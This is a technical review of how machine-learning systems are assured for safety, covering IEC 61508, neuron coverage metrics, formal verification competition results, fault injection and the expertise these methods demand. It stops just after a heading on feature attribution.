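# White-box testing and explainable AI in safety assurance: the cost in expertise and the immaturity of the tools

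## Safety assurance, white-box testing and explainable AI

White-box testing and explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) are two ways of looking inside a machine-learning system to judge whether it is safe. In white-box testing, engineers use the internal structure of a program or model to choose tests and analyse its behaviour. XAI methods make a model's behaviour, or one of its decisions, understandable to people. Both serve safety assurance, which covers the activities across a system's whole life that produce justified confidence that it meets its safety requirements. This matters wherever a wrong output can injure someone, as in road vehicles, aircraft, railways, industrial plant and medical devices.

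Examining the inside of a machine learning system requires people who understand both safety engineering and machine learning, and explainable AI (XAI) is a young field. It is natural to judge this effort against the work safety engineers already do on systems without machine learning.

### How engineers assure a conventional system

The usual reference point is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such a system responding correctly to its inputs. Sector standards for machinery, process plant and nuclear power apply the same principles.

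Work starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might rupture. The hazard analysis produces a safety function, which is something the protective system must do. Here, a valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be. This function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150, which puts it at the second of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

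Each level corresponds to a band of permitted failure rates. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, gives the bands for frequently used and rarely used functions. The risk-reduction factors come from IEC.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
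| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

A factor of 150 means that the valve may fail at most once in 150 demands, a probability of about 0.007.

Reliability is only part of the requirement, however. Fowler, a safety engineering consultant, writes the risk reduction that a safety function actually achieves as

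δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

Here δR(max) is the risk reduction the function would give if it never failed, δR(l) is the part lost when it fails to operate, and δR(c) is the new risk it creates by operating wrongly, for example at the wrong time. δR(max) depends entirely on what the function does and how well it does it. For example, a valve that always opens at 3.6 bar is no use on a vessel that bursts at 3 bar. A failure rate therefore means little until engineers have described the function correctly.

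Failures are either random hardware failures, which arise as components wear out, or systematic failures, which arise from mistakes such as a wrong specification, a software error or a careless modification. The IEC traces the idea of safety integrity levels (SILs) to the importance of systematic failures, and cites a study of 34 control-system incidents published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In that study, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample, drawn from chemical plant and machinery, is too small to support precise percentages. Still, most of these systems were faulty before they entered service, which is a good reason to control how people develop a system as well as how the finished product performs.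 The SIL therefore also sets the rigour of the development process.

Engineers verify and validate a design as it proceeds. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) uses the standard definitions of these terms. Verification means checking whether the product of a development phase satisfies the conditions that applied at the start of that phase, and validation means checking whether the system satisfies its specified requirements. Both depend on someone having written down the conditions and requirements.

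The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the vessel's protection system is acceptably safe". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones about components and operating conditions. An assessor, who may be a person or a body but must be independent of the developers, then judges whether the evidence meets the standard. The first part of the standard already had separate clauses for verification and functional safety assessment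 in its 1998 edition (IEC, 1998).

### Why safety engineers read software from the inside

Black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, cannot assure safety on its own. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, that probability must fall to 0.05, which requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That is about 34,000 years for one unit, or more than three years for ten thousand units running day and night. The test may have to be repeated after a change to the software.

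Engineers examine the program's code because testing only its inputs and outputs can miss some of its behaviour. Suppose the valve controller has a branch that holds the valve shut when the pressure sensor returns no reading. A tester who feeds in pressures and watches the valve may never trigger that branch, but a reviewer who reads the code can find it in minutes. A tool that measures structural coverage, the share of a program's internal elements that the tests have exercised, will list the branch as unexecuted. The reviewer can also trace every requirement to the lines that implement it and ask what any leftover lines are for. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, a research review by Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), calls white-box analysis the norm for safety-critical systems without AI.

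### What changes when behaviour comes from data

A neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images computes its output through layers of simple numerical units. A training algorithm uses example images to set the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights. The code that runs the network is short and readable. It multiplies and adds, and almost any input executes nearly all of it, so a high score for conventional code coverage means very little. Whether the network will miss a child beside a parked van depends on the weights. There may be millions of them, and no single weight implements a requirement, so even a reviewer with complete access to the network learns almost nothing from reading it.

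The specifications of AI functions also tend to be incomplete, ambiguous and at best partly formal. Silva Neto and colleagues observe that engineers often turn to AI because a function is hard to describe exactly. For example, engineers can require a system to detect pedestrians, but nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. In Fowler's terms, the engineers do not know δR(max), which means they cannot tell from the design how much protection the function gives, even with flawless hardware. Specification problems were already the largest single cause of the control-system incidents, even though those functions were much easier to specify.

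Lee and colleagues argue that this breaks the logic of the classical safety case, which relies on precise specifications, identifiable hazards and components whose behaviour people understand. They focus mainly on generative and frontier AI, and some of their concerns are specific to it. Developers of such systems discover capabilities after training, and an outside supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights avoids unannounced updates, but it still lacks a line-by-line specification of its behaviour, which a code reviewer would normally compare the code with.

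### Kinds of testing and kinds of explanation

In black-box testing of a pedestrian detector, engineers might show it ten thousand labelled street scenes and count the people it misses. In white-box testing, they might also record which of the network's internal units those scenes activate, then look for scenes that activate the others. Formal verification also uses the model's internal structure, to prove mathematically that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region.

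A person can directly read the logic of an inherently interpretable model, such as a small decision tree that sends a patient to a specialist if two measurements exceed fixed thresholds. For a model that is not readable, a separate method can compute a post hoc explanation after training, such as a set of if-then rules that approximates a neural network. Groza and colleagues used both approaches in a tool, reviewed by Silva Neto and colleagues, that they built to help ophthalmologists diagnose two retinal diseases. It runs a neural network, a support vector machine (another classifier that is hard to read), a decision tree and a system of hand-written rules side by side. Doctors can read the tree and the hand-written rules directly, but the team had to extract approximate rules from the neural network and the support vector machine afterwards.

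Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, for instance a map of the pixels that most influenced the detector when it missed a cyclist in one photograph. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, for instance a ranking of the measurements that weigh most in a diagnostic model across all patients. A decision tree can provide both, since a doctor can read the whole tree for a global explanation or follow one patient's path through it for a local one.

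Post hoc XAI methods leave a neural network as opaque as before and add a second, simpler account of what it does. That account may be wrong, so it has to be judged on its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what the model computed. Batarseh and colleagues therefore overstate what these methods do when they describe XAI as transforming the black box into a white box. Their phrase also conflates access with understanding. An engineer who has the source code of conventional software can usually work out what it does, but access to a neural network's internals does not bring the same understanding, which is why XAI might be added to white-box analysis.

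### A review of 329 studies

Silva Neto and colleagues, a safety-analysis group at the University of São Paulo, give the most direct statement of what combining white-box testing with explainable AI offers and requires. For their review, they searched five databases on 26 August 2022 and found 5,090 references after removing duplicates. They screened titles, abstracts and keywords and kept 978 references that had some bearing on AI and safety. Of these, 329 appeared to deal specifically with the safety assurance of AI-based systems. The team examined these in full, graded each from 0 to 6 for its quality and relevance to the review, and placed 144 in the top group, with grades of 4 or more.

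Two features of the method affect how reliable the results are. The team excluded preprints to maintain quality, although machine-learning researchers first publish much of their work as preprints. The first author led every step and discussed the results with colleagues in walkthroughs, so the grades reflect one group's judgement.

The team sorted the literature into five approaches:

- black-box testing, as extensive as time allows;
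- safety envelopes, which keep the AI's output within limits that conventional software enforces;
- fail-safe AI, whose architecture or training aims to rule out unsafe behaviour;
- white-box analysis together with XAI;
- assurance processes that run through the system's whole life and may combine the other approaches.

These categories overlap. For example, most of the formal verification tools appear under fail-safe AI, although they also analyze the network's internals.

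Silva Neto and colleagues see two main benefits in white-box analysis with XAI. XAI lets people identify a model's decisions and the reasoning behind them, which makes it easier to apply the white-box analysis that safety engineers already use on other systems. Because the analysis is in-depth, it can also support robust safety arguments.

The case studies behind these benefits are encouraging but rather narrow. In the mid-2000s, Kurd and Kelly designed a neural network to control a gas turbine, starting from fuzzy rules (rules that allow degrees of truth) that human experts wrote to describe the expected behaviour. They could then argue that the network met three safety requirements: no engine surge, no overheating of the turbine blades and no overspeed. Grushin and colleagues translated a network that predicts aircraft degradation into an approximate model with explicit geometric boundaries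 between normal and degraded states. The model tended to err on the side of caution by predicting degradation earlier than expected. Nahata and colleagues used 1,118 hours of data from 20 automated vehicles to train decision trees that predict driving risk, and could trace how much each input variable contributed to a prediction.

Good explanations did not always come with good safety evidence. Silva Neto and colleagues note that the retinal-diagnosis team addressed explainability but not other safety concerns, including a quantitative assessment of the tool's performance. They also found that, across the literature, authors who tested their own methods typically reported positive results.

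Against the benefits the review sets four burdens.

**Multidisciplinary experts.** The approach creates a higher need for people with expertise in both safety and AI.

XAI poses challenges of its own because it is still developing. According to the review's list of open research topics, researchers in 2022 were still asking for systematic metrics for choosing between XAI methods, guidelines on how to structure explanations so that practitioners can use them, and ways to carry uncertainty through a model's reasoning and report it. Without such metrics, an engineer can produce an explanation but has no agreed way to show that it is a good one.

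A model can be understandable and still dangerous, so explainability does not guarantee safety. For this point, the review relies on Jia and colleagues, who studied AI advice on when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator. Another systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, finds explainable AI fundamental to meeting the requirements for AI in automated driving. The two positions are compatible if "fundamental" means necessary for safety but not sufficient.

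White-box analysis of large, opaque networks is, according to the review, "leaning towards unfeasibility on many applications". Among the studies in this group, only those by Kurd's and Grushin's teams had clearly explained neural networks in terms of analytic geometry. Of the 144 top-graded papers, 78 dealt specifically with neural networks or deep learning, the models that are hardest to inspect, and just two dealt explicitly with developing safety-critical AI from decision trees.

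Silva Neto and colleagues also argue that if engineers could properly understand the internals of a large network, they could have designed a simpler and more explainable model to begin with. This seems hasty, because people may come to understand a trained network without having been able to write down its logic beforehand, and the simpler model may perform worse. In a small-scale example, Nahata's team found that random forests, which combine many decision trees and are harder to interpret, predicted driving risk better than single trees.

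The review cites no source for the burden of expertise, though it cites one for each of the other three burdens. It later states, again without a citation, that current safety practitioners are not expected to have a deep knowledge of AI and that training people in both fields is hard and time-consuming. It gives no figures either. The cost of an assurance process, including the effort and skills it requires compared with a conventional project, is one of four topics that the review added to its research agenda because the papers it covered did not raise them.

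The claim is plausible, and it comes from people with experience of safety-critical systems. But it doesn't specify how many such experts a project needs, how long they take to train, or whether one person must master both fields or a safety engineer and a machine-learning engineer could work together. Answering these questions requires evidence from outside the review. The judgement that XAI is an emerging field also needs newer evidence, because the literature search ended in August 2022.

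The remaining questions are what expertise white-box testing and XAI require in a safety project, what that expertise costs, and whether the tools are mature enough for engineers to trust their results and for an assessor to accept those results as evidence.

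## White-box testing of neural networks and what it costs

Safety engineers use structural coverage as one measure of how thoroughly they have tested a conventional program, and the first white-box methods for neural networks copied this idea. Other methods prove properties of a network mathematically, or deliberately damage it to see what happens. All of these methods require people to make choices that the software cannot make.

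### Coverage of code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have executed. Branch coverage also counts the outcomes of decisions, so every "if" has to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A valve controller might open the valve if the pressure is high and the sensor reading is valid. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, for example one with both conditions true and one with both false. Those tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". MC/DC requires a test with both conditions true, one with only the pressure high and one with only the reading valid. Either of the last two would expose the mistake. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC requires at least n + 1 tests, while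 testing every combination requires 2ⁿ.

Full coverage doesn't prove a program correct. It is useful because a reviewer can connect each statement and condition with a requirement.

Conventional code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because almost any input executes nearly all of its code. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data essentially determine the behaviour of a machine-learning component, while instructions determine that of a classical algorithm.

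### Coverage of neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, the network's numerical units, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test, and

neuron coverage = activated neurons / all neurons.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the variant of statement coverage for neural networks. Pei and colleagues compared it with line coverage on ten randomly chosen test samples and concluded that it was a much better measure of thoroughness. Even the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

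Other experiments suggested that the measure was far too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a result in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage is complete.

A network with two hidden neurons shows why. It computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), is very common in real networks. In this example, the inputs lie between 0 and 10, and y must never exceed 5. The test (3, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the test (1, 3) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 2. Both tests give y = 2, which is acceptable, and together they achieve 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. But the input (10, 0) gives y = 10, which violates the requirement. The coverage score also depends heavily on the threshold t. At t = 3, the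 same two tests score 0%.

Ma and colleagues soon introduced several finer criteria in DeepGauge (2018), which compares each neuron's output with its range on the training data. The table applies them to the two tests, using the definitions in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). It counts only the hidden neurons and assumes that each one's output ranged from 0 to 4 in training.

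| Criterion | What the tester counts | Score of (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | Neurons whose output has exceeded t | 100% |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 1 | Neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer | 100% |
| k-multisection neuron coverage, k = 5 | Sections reached, with each neuron's training range split into k equal parts | 40% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Regions reached above and below each neuron's training range | 0% |
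| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons whose output has exceeded their training range | 0% |

Ten more tests, making twelve in total, bring every coverage score to its maximum. In the twelve tests, the inputs differ by 0.4, 1.2, 2, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.5, once with x1 larger and once with x2 larger. Multisection coverage and strong activation coverage both reach 100%. Boundary coverage stops at 50% because a ReLU cannot produce a negative output. The network's output never exceeds 4.5 in these tests, so the tester still misses the violation at (10, 0).

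Two other criteria are meant to measure something closer to the network's decisions. DeepImportance, which Gerasimou and colleagues published in 2020, first identifies the neurons that contribute most to the decisions. It then groups their output values into clusters and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach. The first step uses an explanation method, so an error in the explanation carries over into the coverage score.

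Surprise adequacy compares the neuron outputs for a test with those for the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one version that estimates how likely the test is, given the training set, on the idea that good tests should be surprising. Other versions use distances. In the example, (10, 0) lies well outside the training range, so it would count as very surprising. This would flag the right input, but a tester still needs the limit of 5 to know that the output is wrong.

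MC/DC also has a counterpart, sign-sign coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes it as checking whether a change in the sign of one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. This takes a lot of computation. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which left the criterion out of its evaluation, the computation grows with the number of pairs of tests multiplied by the square of the number of neurons. For 1,000 tests and 10,000 neurons, that is on the order of 10¹⁴ operations.

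### Does coverage predict fault finding?

The case for neuron coverage rests on an analogy with software testing. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that a test suite is more likely to find a fault if it executes more statements, so tests of a network should cover the possible cases of its neurons. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, object that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables and that layers don't correspond to statements. Coverage may therefore not correlate with the property engineers want to test.

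Experiments mostly support the objection. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues started from projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that creates adversarial examples by changing an image slightly, in several steps, until the network misclassifies it. Adding a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage made the method worse at finding adversarial examples, and the resulting images looked less natural.

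Yan and colleagues generated test images with DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, and retrained networks on them. The networks' quality did not improve in proportion to coverage, and PGD found more defects. Because these experiments used fairly small datasets and models, Yang and colleagues repeated and extended them with four datasets and nine models, including higher-resolution images and a larger network.

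Yang and colleagues' replication confirmed that quality did not rise steadily with coverage and that gradient-based methods found more defects. In their most telling experiment, they separated the generated images that increased coverage from those that left it unchanged, retrained models on each group, and found no statistically significant difference in quality. If coverage identified the valuable tests, the images that increased it should have produced better models.

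Gradient-based methods do well because they look for failures directly. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where L is the training loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, and ε is the size of the step. PGD repeats such steps within a fixed limit. In the two-neuron network, the output itself can take the place of L. Starting from (3, 1) with steps of 1 and inputs kept between 0 and 10, the search moves to (4, 0), then (5, 0), then (6, 0), where y = 6 breaks the requirement. It finds the fault in three steps, although the coverage score was already 100% at the start. This search uses the network's internals as well, so the results count against neuron coverage rather than against white-box testing in general.

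One good defence of coverage-driven testing is that it finds different faults from gradient-based methods. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures DeepHunter had uncovered, and retraining on DeepHunter's examples did not repair the failures found by gradient methods. The difference remained when they restricted DeepHunter, which can also rotate and blur images, to the kinds of change that gradient methods make. A team that relies only on PGD could therefore miss failures that a coverage-driven search would find.

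Another reply is that the early criteria were crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which avoids thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². In the two-neuron example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the hidden layer an NLC of 1. Adding a test that produces (10, 0) raises NLC to about 6.2, whereas ordinary neuron coverage stays at 100%.

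NLC has its own problems, however, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examine in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Their main objection is that extra tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In the critics' experiments, test order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

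NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues answer that coverage of networks isn't directly comparable with coverage of software, and that developers should push the value as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can help guide automatic test generation. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped develop surprise adequacy, a competing approach, but anyone can check the arithmetic of their objection.

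The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed list of the faults in a trained network. Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC by assuming that a more diverse test suite should score higher, but their critics reply that diversity and coverage are different. The critics' experiments mostly treat adversarial examples as faults, which leaves out failures such as a detector that misses people in unusual clothing. Meanwhile, the number of criteria keeps growing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists new ones from 2022, 2023 and 2024.

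Computing a coverage score takes less expertise than setting up the tests and interpreting the results. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present DNNCov, a tool that reports six metrics, including a form of MC/DC. They tried it on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomy. A machine-learning engineer still has to choose the criterion, the threshold or number of sections, and the training data that set the ranges. Someone also has to decide the right output for each generated test. DeepXplore partly avoids this by running several networks on the same input and looking for disagreements, but networks with similar training may make the same mistakes. A safety engineer then has to decide what score is high enough, and has no evidence for choosing 90% over 70%.

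### What formal verification proves

In formal verification, the engineer supplies the network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. It can find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. The engineer picks one image x and a small radius ε, and asks whether the network correctly classifies every image x′ whose pixel values all differ from those of x by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The proof covers every combination of such changes, far more than any tester could run, but only for that one image.

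A verifier can attempt a proof with little computation by calculating bounds layer by layer. If both inputs to the earlier two-neuron network are restricted to the range from 0 to 4, they cannot differ by more than 4, so the requirement y ≤ 5 holds. But each hidden neuron can output anything from 0 to 4, so simple bounds give y a range from 0 to 8. The verifier cannot prove the requirement because these bounds don't account for h1 and h2 never being large at the same time.

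An over-approximation calculates a range that contains every possible output, along with some that the network cannot produce. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is sound, but if part of it is unacceptable, the result is inconclusive. Over-approximation saves time, but it fails to prove some properties that are true.

The verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 4. If x2 ≥ x1, the same reasoning applies with the inputs exchanged. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so the proof is complete. The best verifiers today use this method, called branch and bound.

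The difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n of them could have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. In practice, many neurons remain active or remain inactive throughout a small input region, and good bounds eliminate whole groups of cases, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, a proposed solution specifies which neurons are active, which reduces the network to linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve efficiently. Researchers show that the problem is also as hard as any other in NP by translating a known hard problem into a network.

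That problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". One translation works as follows:

- Write true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause above, the neuron max(0, x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- Make the first output equal to 1 minus the sum of all these neurons. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
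- To rule out fractions, use two more neurons for each variable to compute x − max(0, 2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this is zero only at 0 and 1. Add these values to form the second output, which must not exceed 0.

For a 3-SAT problem with v variables and c clauses, the network needs only c + 2v hidden neurons. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether any input meets both output conditions could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Faster computers make it practical to verify larger networks, but they don't remove this obstacle.

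### Network sizes and running times in 2026

An annual competition shows the current practical limit of neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on rented computers of equal cost. A typical entrant used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. "Decided" means that the tool found either a proof or a valid counterexample.

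| Task | Parameters | Questions | Time limit per question | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 per network | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | about 6 minutes on average | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |
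| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

Verification results for ACAS Xu show how much the tools have improved. Its 45 networks advise aircraft when to turn, and each has five inputs and 300 neurons. The original verification runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance proved 98.8% of the settings safe and left 1.2% undecided. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 46 in the published list in under three seconds.

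An undecided setting may be safe, but an assessor cannot count it as proved. Engineers have to allow more computing time, divide the input region further or protect the system in some other way. Decided questions also need interpretation. Of the 186 ACAS Xu answers, 47 were counterexamples, and an engineer who knows aircraft has to judge whether each one shows a dangerous manoeuvre or a property that was too strict.

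A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner answered every question about it, though some of those questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers were much harder despite having only two or three layers, because their more complicated operations are difficult to bound.

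Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it lowers accuracy. Six image classifiers in the competition were trained this way. With ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robust classification for only 66.04%. At ε = 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.19% and 35.49%. Even with 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about the six networks, and those timeouts alone took about 830 hours of running time.

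Overall, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. That figure can't be applied to the networks engineers would like to use, because the participants choose the benchmarks and the developers of some benchmarks simplify networks to suit the tools. The object detector in the competition, for example, is a version of YOLO with a much smaller core and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Bensalem and colleagues think traditional verification methods are unlikely to scale to modern networks with millions or billions of neurons, and they turn to statistical guarantees instead. The tools in the competition have since handled larger networks, but large models remain well beyond what it covers.

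### The work that the verifier leaves to people

Writing the property to be checked is often the hardest part. For the network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component, Collins Aerospace specified that small changes in the sensor readings should have a limited effect on the prediction, that the prediction should move in the right direction when certain inputs change, and that particular input ranges should lead to particular output ranges. A machine-learning engineer can encode these properties but would struggle to come up with them without knowing how components wear out.

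Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, so engineers who verify a pedestrian detector check local robustness instead, meaning that the output stays the same within a chosen region around a given input. How useful the proof is depends on that region. One benchmark tests recognition of indoor objects when the camera moves. The best tools answered 99% of its questions, but the permitted movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre. Even flawless proofs may therefore have almost no bearing on a robot that travels across a room.

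Engineers may also have to rebuild the system before a tool can accept it. The designers of a benchmark on database software replaced a tree of small networks with a single larger one because verifiers could not easily handle the switch between networks. A team working on power grids had to put the equations for the electrical limits into the network itself because the specification language had no trigonometric functions. A new version of the language, released for the 2026 competition, can express nonlinear operations and properties involving several networks. Engineers who alter a network for the verifier also have to show that the proof applies to the version they will install.

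Ladner and colleagues report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier meant partly to show what non-expert practitioners can achieve with modest computing resources. It decided 1,551 questions in the main track, or 46%, while the winner decided 94%. The gap suggests that a safety team using simple methods would leave many answerable questions open. It does not measure the value of a specialist, because it reflects better algorithms and hardware as well as expertise.

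Competition results may also overstate how well the specialist tools perform. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants in the previous edition chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. A safety team would have to find suitable settings for its own network. Several of the tools also need commercial licences for optimisation or mathematical software.

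The effort needed to build a verifier may be falling quickly. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, decided 3,108 questions in the main track with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Bak is an experienced verification researcher and one of the competition's organisers, so this is evidence that AI can save an expert's time. It is only weak evidence about whether a newcomer could have built the same tool or recognised a subtle error in it.

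In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Such errors are a serious concern, because a wrong proof is worse than no proof. Even the winner made one, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, made 94. Agate made 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

A claimed proof is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network on it. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, whereas the winner reported 123. Those results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check, which would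 help an assessor a great deal.

A proof may also fail to hold for the installed network, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the installed network rounds its calculations. If an output is very close to a limit, a change in hardware or in the order of operations can move it to the other side. The competition fixes the software versions and allows a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs when it checks counterexamples. In a safety project, an engineer who understands numerical computing has to choose a suitable margin and justify it.

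Bensalem and colleagues recommend searching for failures and examining explanations first, and starting formal verification only when neither reveals an error. This order is sensible because gradient-based search can reject a bad network in minutes, saving the hours of computing time and the scarce specialists' attention that verification would take.

### Fault injection

Coverage and verification usually assume that the hardware calculates correctly, so engineers use fault injection to test what happens when it doesn't. They change a stored weight or an intermediate result, as a radiation strike or a failing memory chip might, and compare the output with that of the unaltered network. Fault injection addresses random hardware failures, which IEC 61508 treats separately from design mistakes.

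In the two-neuron network, a single flipped sign bit could turn h1 into max(0, x1 + x2), a fault that is harmless for some inputs and dangerous for others. For the input (3, 1), the output rises from 2 to 4, still within the limit of 5. For (3, 3), it rises from 0 to 6 and breaks the requirement.

TensorFI automates such experiments for programs written with TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. Flipping every bit of every value in a large network would take far too long, and random trials can miss the few flips that cause failures. In many network operations, a larger disturbance at one point causes a larger error in the output, so if flipping one bit of a number causes a failure, flipping a more significant bit usually will too. BinFI therefore searches for the boundary between harmless and harmful bits by repeated halving, which takes about five trials for a 32-bit number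 instead of 32.

Fault injection requires a hardware specialist to decide which faults are realistic and how often they occur, and a safety engineer to define which output errors are dangerous. A changed confidence score may not matter, for example, but a missed pedestrian does. The machine-learning engineer can then protect the most sensitive values, for instance by limiting their range or calculating them twice. Fault injection requires less new theory than formal verification, and its results fit more easily into existing hardware safety analysis. However, it only compares the network's output with and without the injected fault, so it will not reveal a pedestrian that the undamaged network already misses.

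## How explanation methods work and where they fail

Testing may show that a pedestrian detector misses a person beside a parked van, but engineers also need to know what led to the miss to repair the detector. Explanation methods are one way to find out. They differ in their inputs, calculations and results, so two of them can give different explanations of the same decision.

### Feature attribution

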